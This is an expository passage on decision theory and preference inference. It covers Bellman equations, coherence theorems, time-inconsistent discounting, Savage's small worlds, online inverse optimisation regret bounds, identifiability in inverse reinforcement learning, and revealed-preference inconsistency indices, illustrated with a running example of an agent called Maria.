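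Every entry before the last column satisfies the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), taken over all places s′ that she can reach from s.

If the last column is right and the equation holds everywhere else, each entry is the best result Maria can get from that position, because the last column makes the one before it right, which makes the one before that right, and so on. To get this result, she moves each day to the place with the highest entry for the next day. With 30 days instead of three, there would be about 108 billion routes from home but only 90 entries.

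If we change the junction's entry on day 2 from 7 to 3, it fails its check, because it should be the highest of 4, 1 and 7. We can find this mistake without looking at the rest of the table. Home on day 1 also fails its check, because its entry is still 7 but the best entry within reach is now 4. The other four checks succeed. If Maria trusted this table, she would stay at home on day 1 and end up with 4 instead of 7.

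These checks can't detect a mistake about what she wants. If we change the coast's final value from 7 to 2 and recalculate the earlier columns, all six checks still pass, but the table gives the best plan for someone with different tastes.

The method also requires the state to include everything that affects later options. If Maria had a ticket for only one journey, we would need separate entries for being at the junction with and without it. If she enjoys rewards along the way and trains sometimes fail to run, the equation becomes

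V(s, t) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, t + 1)],

where r is the immediate reward and P is the probability of reaching s′.

If there is no last day, the equation may not determine the values. For example, if there are no rewards and she doesn't discount the future, a table passes every check whether its entries are all 7 or all 1,000. But if rewards are bounded and she discounts future value by a constant factor below 1 each day, only one bounded table passes.

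### What coherence demands of an agent

John Wentworth uses the Bellman equation in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* to explain what it means for an agent's values to be coherent. In his main example, a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it using four operations, such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. Only the final number scores points. From 23, the player can reach 22, 23, 25 or 70, so the value of having 23 on one turn must equal the highest value among those four numbers on the next turn.

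This condition doesn't depend on what the final numbers are worth, so we can check whether the values an agent acts on serve some goal about the final outcome without knowing what that goal is. If the check fails, the agent isn't maximising any utility function over final outcomes.

The agent might still be maximising a utility function that includes what happens on the way. All the entries in Maria's corrupted table are correct if being at the junction on day 2 lowers her utility by 4 units and being at home on day 1 raises it by 3. Wentworth points out that we can explain any table this way by working backwards and adding whatever immediate utility makes up the difference. Coherence is therefore a real restriction only when the agent's goal concerns something later than most of her choices.

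An observer often sees only an agent's choices, and inferring the values behind them is a problem in itself. But some choices rule out every nontrivial goal. Wentworth describes an agent that, with one move left, would swap a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. These choices form a cycle, like Maria's choices among plans a, b and c, so they fit only values that rank all three foods equally.

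Wentworth's follow-up, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), generalises this. It assumes that the result of every action is certain, that the agent can see the whole state, and that only the final state has value. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state at each time. The theorem shows that some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good. For example, if the agent can go from any state to any other, always staying put is optimal only if each state is at least as good as every other.

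For the general proof, suppose the agent can reach both A and B from two different states, and goes to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A and B must be equally valuable, so the final states that the policy reaches from them must be equally good. If a chain of such ties connects all the final states, they are all equally good. If not, we can rank the groups of tied states and number them, which gives a goal that the policy maximises.

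This last step only works if we also count longer cycles as inconsistencies. The agent with the cookie, carrot and pizza never reverses a choice between two foods, but all three foods must still be tied.

The proof doesn't involve anyone exploiting the agent through a series of trades. It also extends to nearly optimal policies. If the agent always gets within ε of the best value, it can choose inconsistently between A and B only when the values of A and B differ by at most ε.

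One of the two main objections in the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* was that coherence theorems usually start with preferences and derive a utility function, while this one starts by assigning values to outcomes. Wentworth replied that he wanted to describe systems that optimise something far away, and that a utility function over the distant outcome expresses what such a system is doing. The theorem is therefore a useful test of whether an agent has a distant goal, but not an argument that the agent should have one.

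*There are no coherence theorems* makes a related criticism, arguing that none of the better-known results shows that an agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The toy theorem doesn't show this either. Someone who can't compare home with the coast, and so stays wherever she is, violates the theorem's condition for having a goal, but she never ends up anywhere she considers worse.

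The other objection was that the theorem doesn't constrain an agent's choices if different paths never lead to the same state. Suppose an agent goes to prize room A if she enters by the front door and to prize room B if she enters by the side door. Her choices are inconsistent if each room counts as the same outcome whichever door she used. But if the state records which door she used, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different outcomes, and she may value them differently. Wentworth accepts that the theorem is trivial in such cases. To apply it, we have to decide which differences in history the agent is allowed to care about.

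The proof also fails if the agent is uncertain which state she is in. We can often recover the Bellman equation by treating her beliefs as the state, but an observer then needs to know what she believes.

### When tomorrow's self disagrees

So far, Maria has ranked the final outcomes the same way every day. Suppose instead that she counts today's rewards in full and multiplies all later ones by 0.5. On Sunday she can plan to take a reward of 6 on Monday or a reward of 10 on Tuesday. Both are in the future, so they are worth 3 and 5 to her, and she plans to wait for the 10. On Monday the 6 counts in full and the 10 is still worth only 5, so she takes the 6.

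No single utility function over the two rewards can explain both decisions, because they rank those rewards in opposite orders. Judged by her Sunday preferences, Monday's decision leaves her 2 units of utility worse off, so if she foresaw it on Sunday, she would give up almost that much to stop herself from changing her mind.

Impatience alone doesn't cause this. If she halved the value of a reward for each day of delay, the rewards would be worth 3 and 2.5 on Sunday, and 6 and 5 on Monday, so she would choose the 6 both times. In the mid-1950s Robert Strotz showed that if discounting depends only on the length of the delay, an agent will generally stick to her plans only if she discounts at a constant rate.

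She can also prefer 6 today to 10 tomorrow, and 10 in eight days to 6 in seven, without contradicting herself. These are four different options, so a utility function with a separate weight for each calendar date could fit both choices. She contradicts herself only if she faces the same two dated rewards again and changes her mind.

One response is to treat Maria on Sunday and Maria on Monday as different agents, each with her own utility function. We can then predict what she will do by treating her decisions as moves in a game and working backwards. But good decisions by each self may not add up to a good plan. Suppose she could also wait until Wednesday for a reward of 18:

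- On Tuesday she would take the 10, because the 18 is worth only 9 to her.
- On Monday she foresees this, so she compares 6 with 5 and takes the 6.

On Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, Maria would have valued the 18 at 9. She values taking the 6 at only 3 on Sunday and 6 on Monday, and at nothing on Tuesday if she ignores past rewards. All three selves would have been better off waiting until Wednesday. This approach therefore gives up the global utility function. To say which plan is best for Maria as a whole, we would have to decide how much each self counts.

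The alternative is to keep one utility function but let it depend on the date of the decision. Taking 6 on Monday, as judged on Sunday, then becomes a different option from taking 6 on Monday, as judged on Monday. This removes the contradiction, but only because the two problems no longer share any options. If utility can vary with the date without limit, this approach could explain any change of mind. It also doesn't settle whether Maria should bind herself on Sunday. We can make it testable by requiring the factor to be 0.5 on every date, since she should then always take today's reward if it is more than half the later one.

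### Savage's small worlds

Under uncertainty, the agent also has to choose which possibilities to distinguish. As in the example of Jones and his car, an outcome that is certain in one of Savage's small worlds becomes a gamble when we describe the situation more fully.

Savage's *grand world* is a description that leaves out nothing relevant. Each state in a small world is a set of grand-world states. For the two worlds to be consistent, the agent's preferences in the small world must satisfy Savage's axioms, and each small-world event must have the same probability as the corresponding set of grand-world states. The preferences can satisfy the axioms even when the probabilities don't match.

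To see why, let pᵢ be the grand-world probability of small state i, and let vᵢ(f) be the average grand-world utility of outcome f in that state. An act that gives outcome fᵢ in state i then has an expected utility of

Σ pᵢvᵢ(fᵢ).

If the agent's small-world preferences satisfy the axioms, they also maximise Σ qᵢw(fᵢ) for some probabilities qᵢ and some utility function w. Both sums are additive representations of the same ranking, so they can differ only by a common unit and separate zeros. For any two outcomes f and g, and some positive constant k,

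pᵢ[vᵢ(f) − vᵢ(g)] = k qᵢ[w(f) − w(g)].

When we sum this over all the states, the left-hand side is the difference in grand-world utility between getting f for certain and getting g for certain. So w is the correct utility function, up to the choice of zero and unit. But qᵢ equals pᵢ only if the difference vᵢ(f) − vᵢ(g) is the same in every small state.

Here is a case where it isn't. Maria thinks there is a 1/3 chance that her employer will close next year. An extra euro is worth 2 units of utility to her if it closes and 1 unit if it doesn't. She can win 100 euros by betting on either outcome:

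- A bet that it closes is worth 1/3 × 200, or about 67 units.
- A bet that it stays open is worth 2/3 × 100, which is also about 67.

She is therefore indifferent, and all her bets for euros look like those of someone who thinks the chance of closure is 1/2. Her choices needn't violate any of Savage's axioms. But suppose the prize is a concert ticket, which she would enjoy equally in either case. She will then bet that her employer stays open, and her choices will reveal the correct probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

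The two sets of bets involve the same two states, and each set is internally consistent. An observer who used the probabilities from one set to predict Maria's choices in the other would predict wrongly, even though she has a single utility function over the grand world.

Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that people construct their small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences in them. Analysing a decision using expected utility then means arguing by analogy with a gambler in a game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be convincing. On this view, Maria may have no grand-world probabilities for her bets to misrepresent. This avoids the problem of matching small and grand worlds, but it means there may be no global utility function to reconstruct.

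*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) proposes that agents enlarge their small worlds as they deliberate, and accept that this may change their choices. Savage had assumed that an agent's preferences already take account of anything she leaves out, so making it explicit couldn't change her decision. An agent who keeps changing the model could endorse two bets that together guarantee a loss, but the paper argues that nobody who had committed to the first bet would then take the second. This is a reasonable defence of the agent, but an observer may still be left with choices that don't fit one utility function.

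The philosopher James Joyce discussed small worlds in his 1999 book on causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would cause. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) reports his argument that David Lewis's version of the theory doesn't apply to the small-world decisions people actually face. Lewis's states specify how everything the agent cares about depends on what she does, which is far more detail than anyone considers in practice.

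Joyce wanted small-world preferences to be the agent's best estimate of her grand-world preferences, and favoured formulas that give the same answer however finely we divide the possibilities. We can get the same answer in Maria's case by giving each prize its average utility in each state. Suppose that if her employer closes, she is equally likely to find work quickly or not, and that a euro is worth 1 unit to her if she does and 3 if she doesn't. The bet on closure is then worth 1/6 × 100 + 1/6 × 300, which is still about 67.

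However, her bets for euros then no longer determine her probabilities. Her bets fit a 1/3 chance of closure if euros are worth twice as much to her in that case, but they also fit a 2/3 chance if euros are worth half as much. To decide between these explanations, the observer needs other evidence, such as her bets for concert tickets.

### Combining dates and states

Suppose a coin toss determines what Maria receives on Monday and Tuesday. We know how she values two simpler kinds of option. When payments are certain, she adds the two days' payments together. When a gamble pays out on only one day, she is pessimistic and gives a weight of 2/3 to the worse result and 1/3 to the better one. These two local utility functions agree on their overlap, which consists of certain payments on a single day.

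Now we offer her 1 euro on Monday if the coin lands heads and 1 euro on Tuesday if it lands tails. If she adds up the days first, she gets 1 euro in either case, so the offer is worth 1. If she values each day's gamble first, each is worth 1/3, and the total is 2/3. Both methods are consistent with everything we know about her, so the local utility functions don't determine the global one.

*The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question* (Li, Rohde and Wakker, 2026) shows that each method has a drawback. Suppose Maria adds up the days first. She receives 2 euros on Tuesday for one of the two results of the coin toss, and she can choose whether to receive an extra euro on Monday if the coin lands heads or if it lands tails. The table adds numbers to one of the paper's examples and shows how she values the whole package.

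| Tuesday's payment | Extra euro on Monday if heads | Extra euro on Monday if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 euros if tails | 4/3 | 1 |
| 2 euros if heads | 1 | 4/3 |

Her choice between Monday's gambles depends on Tuesday's, because she wants to avoid a low total. So she can't solve Monday's problem separately, even though she added up the days and was pessimistic only about the coin.

If she values each day's gamble first, she can solve each day's problem separately, but not each state's, because her best choice in one state depends on what she would receive in the other. Suppose a coin is tossed. If it lands tails, she will receive 1 euro on Monday. If it lands heads, she will receive 1 euro on Monday or Tuesday, whichever she chooses. Choosing Monday gives her a certain euro that day, worth 1. Choosing Tuesday gives her a gamble on each day, worth 2/3 in total, so she chooses Monday. If the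 payment for tails were on Tuesday, she would choose Tuesday.

Pessimism always forces her to give up one kind of separability or the other. Li and colleagues assume that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that more money is always better. They prove that if a better gamble on any date, or a better series of payments in any state, always improves the whole package, the agent must maximise *discounted expected utility*:

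Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ dⱼ U(xᵢⱼ),

where xᵢⱼ is the payment in state i on date j, pᵢ is the probability of the state and dⱼ is the weight of the date. The order of the sums then makes no difference.

This follows from Gorman's theorem on overlapping groups. With two states (heads and tails) and two dates (Monday and Tuesday), there are four payments. The payments for heads form a separable group, and so do the payments on each day. The heads group overlaps Monday's group in one payment and Tuesday's group in the other. These linked groups include all four payments, so utility must be additive.

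The result also means that the same function U describes both the agent's attitude to risk and her willingness to move money between dates. An observer could therefore measure U using gambles and apply it to savings, but only if the agent satisfies all these conditions. Economists have often criticised each of the main implications of discounted expected utility, including this one.

Li and colleagues find the same dilemma in debates about fairness, across people instead of dates. Suppose a planner can give a prize to one of two people. Peter Diamond argued that it is fairer to toss a coin than to give it to one person outright, although one person ends up without it either way. On his view, the best choice in one state depends on what happens in the other. John Broome argued that it is better for the two people to win or lose together than for exactly one to win, even if each has a 1/2 chance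 of winning in both cases. The best gamble for one person then depends on the other's.

If an agent has to give up one kind of separability, Li and colleagues generally recommend keeping separability across states with known probabilities. Only one state can occur, so what happens in one can't physically affect another, whereas Monday's dinner can affect how much someone enjoys Tuesday's. They rank separability as most plausible for known risks, then ambiguous events, then different people, and least plausible for dates. They describe this ranking as informal and accept that other considerations may override it.

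For Maria, it suggests adding up the days first. We can test whether she does this by offering her a choice between the two-day coin toss and a certain 80 cents on Monday. She will choose the coin toss if she adds up the days first, since it is then worth 1 euro to her, and the 80 cents if she values each day's gamble first.

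## Inferring one objective from many solved problems

Afriat's construction assumes so little about the shape of the utility function that infinitely many functions remain possible. Suppose an observer also knows that Maria scores each option by a weighted sum of its attributes, but doesn't know the weights. Finding the weights from her solutions is an *inverse optimisation* problem.

### What each choice reveals

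Each month Maria's employer offers her a menu of bonuses. A bonus (x₁, x₂) consists of x₁ hours off and x₂ tens of euros, and she picks the one with the highest w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Doubling both weights wouldn't change any of her choices, so we can fix the scale by requiring w₁ + w₂ = 1. We also assume that neither weight is negative. Whenever she chooses one bonus over another, the chosen one must score at least as high:

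| Maria chooses | over | so | which gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 3w₁ ≥ 2w₂ | w₁ ≥ 0.4 |
| (0, 3) | (2, 0) | 3w₂ ≥ 2w₁ | w₁ ≤ 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | w₁ ≥ w₂ | w₁ ≥ 0.5 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 2 ≥ 1 | nothing |

After these choices, w₁ must be between 0.5 and 0.6, so an hour off is worth between 10 and 15 euros to her. With more than two attributes, each rejected option rules out the weights on one side of a flat surface, and the remaining weights form a region with flat sides.

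A problem is informative only if the best option differs across the remaining weights. A choice between (2, 2) and (1, 1) reveals nothing, because (2, 2) has more of both attributes and so is best under every remaining weight. The first menu was informative, but offering it again would reveal nothing new. The best menu splits the remaining range. Nine hours off and 110 euros tie at w₁ = 0.55, so either answer would halve the range. Ten such questions would shrink it about a thousandfold.

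A larger menu can bound the weight from both sides. If Maria chose (2, 2) over both (3, 0) and (0, 3), w₁ would have to be between 1/3 and 2/3, but its exact value would still be unknown. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) notes more generally that if an agent picks a corner of the feasible set, a cone of weights fits the choice. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) adds that when a linear problem has a unique solution, that solution is always a corner, so watching an agent solve the same problem many times doesn't determine the weights. A curved set of options can reveal much more. If someone can have any bonus with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 25 and chooses (3, 4), the weights must be in the ratio 3 to 4.

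### Learning from one choice at a time

In 2017, Andreas Bärmann, Sebastian Pokutta and Oskar Schneider turned inverse optimisation into a prediction game. Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, give the full version. A learner starts with a guess ŵ at the weights. In each round:

1. The learner sees the menu and recommends x̂, the best option according to ŵ.
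2. The agent chooses x, the best option according to the true weights w.
3. The learner moves ŵ to ŵ + η(x − x̂), where η is a small step size, and then to the nearest permitted weights.

After a correct recommendation, nothing changes. After a mistake, the learner puts more weight on whatever the agent's choice had more of.

Suppose Maria's true w₁ is 0.56, and the learner starts with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and a step size of 0.05. On the first menu, the learner recommends 20 euros, but Maria takes the three hours. The step gives weights of 0.45 and 0.60, which the learner replaces with the nearest pair that adds up to 1, 0.425 and 0.575. It gets the second menu right. On the third, it wrongly recommends 10 euros over an hour off and moves to 0.475 and 0.525. If this menu comes up again, the learner makes the same mistake and moves to 0.525 and 0.475. From then on, it gets all four menus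 right.

The *regret* is the total utility, measured by Maria's own weights, that she would have lost by following the recommendations. The first mistake would have lost her 0.80 and the other two 0.12 each, for a total of 1.04.

To see why regret stays under control, let δ = x − x̂. Maria's choice is at least as good as the recommendation according to w, and the recommendation is at least as good according to ŵ, so

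w·δ ≥ 0 ≥ ŵ·δ.

The regret in this round, w·δ, is therefore at most (w − ŵ)·δ. The learner's step changes the squared distance between ŵ and w by at most

−2η(w − ŵ)·δ + η²‖δ‖².

A mistake that causes Maria a large loss therefore moves the guess closer to the truth. The squared distance can't fall below zero, which limits her total loss. If D is the initial distance and no two options on a menu are more than K apart, adding up the changes over T rounds shows that total regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηTK²/2. Setting η = D/(K√T) makes this bound DK√T, so the average regret per round is at most DK/√T, which goes to zero as T grows.

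However, the learned weights may never become correct. In the example, the learner stops at 0.525 although the true weight is 0.56, because nothing in these four menus moves it further. Bärmann and colleagues give an extreme case in which every available option has none of the first attribute, so a learner that puts nearly all the weight on that attribute still makes perfect recommendations.

A new menu can expose the mistake. If the employer offers nine hours or 110 euros, the learner recommends the money, but Maria takes the hours. The regret bound covers such errors, since it holds even if an adversary picks the menus. It doesn't help an observer who no longer sees her choices and has to predict what she would do with a new kind of menu. The bound may be enough for someone who wants good recommendations, but it leaves anyone trying to reconstruct U with only a function that would have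 worked on past menus.

### Regret that stops growing

Under a bound of DK√T, total regret can still grow without limit. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) reduced the bound to the order of d ln T, where d is the number of attributes, using an algorithm whose work per round doesn't increase with T. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) then gave a bound that is proportional to d and doesn't depend on T. But the computation its method needs grows as a power of T, and the exponent rises with d.

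In *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) achieved regret of the same order with a fast algorithm. The algorithm records the directions in which it has already corrected the weights and takes shorter steps in those directions than in new ones. Cogentic, an AI system for mathematical discovery, found the main result from a single prompt.

The best possible order is √d. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reached it with a randomised method, but the bound was about two million times √d and the running time might be enormous. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) brought the bound below 13√d with a fast, deterministic method. This method changes the algorithm of Cai and colleagues so that it discards an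 entry in its record once the guess has moved far enough from where it was when the entry was made.

These bounds assume that the vector of weights and every option have length at most 1, so a single mistake adds at most 2 to the regret. With d = 100 attributes, total regret stays below 130 however many choices the agent makes. No method can guarantee total regret below √d, or 10 here. Suppose that in round i the agent chooses between one unit and minus one unit of attribute i, and that its weight on each attribute is equally likely to be 1/√d or −1/√d. Earlier rounds don't help the learner predict the choice, so it is wrong half the time on average. Each mistake adds 2/√d to the regret, so the expected total over d rounds is √d.

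Regret can be finite even with infinitely many mistakes, because the mistakes could become smaller and smaller. But if every wrong recommendation adds at least Δ to the regret, there can be at most 13√d/Δ of them.

### Why one environment cannot fix a reward function

When a choice also changes the agent's later options, the observer may not be able to tell whether the agent made it for its immediate reward or for where it leads, since Bellman's equation includes both. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reward r(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Economists study the same problem as dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how the two fields independently arrived at similar formulas.

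In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to change a reward function without changing which plans are best. Let Φ be any bounded function of the state, and let γ be the discount factor, which is below 1. Whenever the agent goes from s to s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. If a plan leads through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms have a discounted total of

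[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because everything else cancels. Every plan that starts from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount. This change is known as *potential shaping*.

For example, suppose Maria is either at home or at the coast each day, and can stay where she is or take a train to the other place. Her discount factor is 0.5. Her choices are noisy: the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their long-run value. From either place, she picks the action that leads to the coast three times out of four, so the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.10. Here are two explanations:

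- *She likes being at the coast.* Each day there is worth 2.20 more than a day at home. Tomorrow's 2.20 is worth 1.10 to her today.
- *She likes choosing the coast.* Any action that leads there gives her an immediate 1.10, and the two places are otherwise equally good.

Shaping with Φ = 2.20 at the coast and 0 at home turns the first reward function into the second, so no amount of data from this environment can distinguish the two.

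Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom remains for noisy agents like Maria. Let π(a|s) be the probability that she takes action a in state s. For any function v of the states, exactly one reward function produces both her behaviour and the long-run values v:

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

The observer can therefore choose one number freely for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, where the observer also can't learn the rewards of situations that never arise. An agent who never makes mistakes reveals even less, because her choices show which action is best but not how much better it is than the others.

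### Learning from several environments

The observer could distinguish the two explanations by watching Maria at a time when she doesn't care about tomorrow (γ = 0). If she likes being at the coast, she will choose each action half the time, because neither affects today's reward. If she likes choosing the coast, she will still choose it three times out of four.

Changing the trains can also help distinguish the two rewards. If the trains start running only half the time, and she stays where she is when hers doesn't run, the two rewards predict different choices. If she likes being at the coast, she will pick the action that can take her there, or keep her there, about 68 per cent of the time. If she likes choosing the coast, the figure is still 75 per cent. But if the 1.10 came from arriving at the coast rather than from choosing it, this reward would be a shaped version of the first one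 in both environments, and changing the trains couldn't distinguish them. The identification results below therefore assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The formula above gives one expression for r in each environment, and setting them equal gives linear equations for the two unknown value functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. Write the blocks

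(I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ)

one below another for all the actions. If there are n states, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank can't be 2n, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour.

If only the discount factor changes, there is a simpler test. We subtract every other action's transition matrix from that of the first action, stack the results, and check whether the rank is n − 1. In Maria's case, staying leaves the two states as they are and the train swaps them, so the difference is

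| | Home | Coast |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | −1 |
| Coast | −1 | 1 |

This has rank 1, which is n − 1, so two discount factors are enough.

Some rewards cannot be inferred from behaviour, however many environments we observe. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens whenever the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. If Maria enjoys sunny days wherever she is, her enjoyment adds the same amount to the value of every plan, so it never affects what she does.

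The observer may also be able to choose the environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that an observer who can set the transition probabilities freely needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn as much about the reward as is theoretically possible. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner creates new environments for another agent and tries to learn only the strategically relevant part of that agent's reward.

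Some environments are more useful than others for inferring a reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same reward features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first.

These methods also require the observer to know the discount factors. If the observer thinks Maria's usual discount factor is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the data from her two levels of patience still fit perfectly, but the coast appears to be worth 4.39 more than home instead of 2.20. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports the same problem in a small test environment with two agents. Every pair of discount factors tried gave a unique reward function, and about 40 per cent of these functions generalised badly to new tasks.

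How much this matters depends on what the reward function is for. Rawat and Rust describe a model for Google Maps that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 per cent. It could do this without finding the travellers' true rewards, as long as it ranked the routes well. In another of their examples, economists used estimated preferences to predict what would happen if Denmark cut its tax on new cars. That tax had hardly changed in the past, so a reward function that merely reproduced past behaviour wouldn't be enough for the prediction.

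### When aims and errors look the same

So far, Maria has either chosen the best option or made random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer if her mistakes may be systematic. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases.

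For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Maria's choices of bonuses, for instance, have at least three explanations:

- She gives hours a weight of 0.56 and money a weight of 0.44, and always picks the best option.
- Her weights are −0.56 and −0.44, and she always picks the worst option.
- She doesn't care about bonuses at all, and follows a fixed rule that happens to select the same ones.

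All three explanations give the same result for every menu, so observing more menus can't distinguish between them. Observing more environments doesn't help either, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the strange explanations are not more complicated, so we can't rule them out by preferring simpler ones. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the third contains little else. A realistic account of a person's aims and biases is probably longer. The second explanation only adds two minus signs to the first, so it is about as simple. This argument is partly informal, because the length of an explanation depends on the programming language used to write it, and a contrived language could make the realistic account the shortest. Even so, anyone who thinks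 that simplicity alone will reveal what an agent wants has to show why it would.

The observer therefore has to assume something about how aims lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and stress that observation alone can't supply them.

Cao, Rolland and their colleagues assume that mistakes are random and that better actions are more likely, with a known amount of noise. This assumption cannot be tested in a single environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that it can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen, and that the fitted reward may not be the agent's own. Two environments allow a partial test. If greater patience made Maria more likely to stay both at home and at the coast, no reward function would fit her behaviour under this assumption. But a reversed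 reward paired with a reversed planner would still pass the test whenever the originals did.

An observer who models an agent's mistakes as random noise will take a repeated mistake for a preference. Owain Evans and colleagues instead modelled specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated them together with the agent's preferences. This works only if the model includes the biases the agent has.

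Other assumptions limit the size of the agent's mistakes without describing them. Sakaue and colleagues' regret bound grows only with the square root of the total utility she loses through her mistakes. Cai and colleagues assume only that each of her choices is at least as good, by her own standards, as what the learner recommended. Both results guarantee recommendations nearly as good as her own choices, but they don't guarantee that the learner finds the correct weights.

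Finally, the agent may still be learning what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two assumptions about such an agent. If her average regret goes to zero, an observer can do almost as well as she does by copying her previous choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values the other options. If she instead chooses noisily and her estimates converge to the true rewards, the observer can recover those rewards from how often she picks each option, provided the observer knows how noisy her choices are and what the rewards add up to.

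## Measuring and repairing inconsistency between local solutions

Long records of real purchases usually violate GARP somewhere. An observer who gave up on a global utility function at the first violation could therefore construct one for few agents. We need to know how serious a violation is, and what we assume about the agent when we repair it.

Suppose apples cost 1 euro a kilo and pears cost 2, and Maria buys 1 kilo of apples and 2 of pears. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 kilos of apples and 1 of pears. She spends 5 euros each week, but each week she could have bought the other week's fruit for 4. Her choices therefore rank each bundle strictly above the other, which is impossible under any utility function.

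### Three measures of one contradiction

In 1973 Afriat proposed allowing a margin of error. We count a bundle as rejected only if it would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent. *Afriat's efficiency index* is the highest e at which the violations disappear (strictly, the upper limit of such values). Each week, Maria could have bought the other bundle for 4/5 of what she spent, so her index is 0.8. For a longer record, we can run the GARP test at e = 0.5, then raise e if the data pass or lower it if they fail, halving the step each time. Ten tests give the index to within about 0.001.

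Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain what the number means. Whatever Maria's utility function is, one of her two bundles is at least as good as the other. In the week she bought the other one, she could have had it for 4 euros instead of 5. So in at least one week, 20 per cent of her spending was unnecessary. There is also a utility function under which she never overspent by more than that:

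U(x, y) = min{x + 2y, 2x + y},

where x and y are kilos of apples and pears. Both bundles have a utility of 4, and the cheapest way to reach that costs 4 euros in either week. We get this function from Afriat's construction by shrinking each budget to 80 per cent, so the index comes with a utility function that nearly fits.

The *money-pump index* measures how much a trader could make from the contradiction. Imagine a trader who buys each bundle at the other week's prices, for 4 euros, and sells it to Maria at the prices she actually paid, for 5. The trader makes 2 euros on sales of 10, so the index is 0.2. For a longer cycle of purchases x₁, …, xₙ at prices p₁, …, pₙ, the index is

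Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ, with xₙ₊₁ = x₁.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) introduced this index in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* and stressed that the trader is fictional.

The *Houtman–Maks index* is based on the largest consistent set of choices. Here we have to discard one of Maria's two purchases, and it doesn't matter which.

These measures can disagree. In the table, only Maria's purchase in the second week changes.

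| Second week's purchase | Efficiency index | Money-pump index | Choices to discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kilos of apples, 1 of pears (5 euros) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2.5 kilos of apples (5 euros) | 0.8 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 5 kilos of apples (10 euros) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Apart from its units, the second row is an example from Echenique (2021), *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*. Maria could have had those apples for half of what she spent in the first week, but this doesn't lower the efficiency index, because we need to break only one link to remove a cycle, and the weakest is still at 0.8. In the third row, the 5 kilos of apples would have cost exactly what she spent in the first week. Any e below 1 breaks that link, so she gets a perfect score despite the violation.

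The efficiency index also doesn't measure how often an agent contradicts herself. Echenique describes two shoppers who share the same two sets of tastes. Over ten trips, one shopper uses the second set only once, while the other alternates. Both have an efficiency index of 0.8, and their contradictory pairs of trips have the same average money-pump index of 0.3. The Houtman–Maks index distinguishes them, because we have to discard one trip for the first shopper and five for the second.

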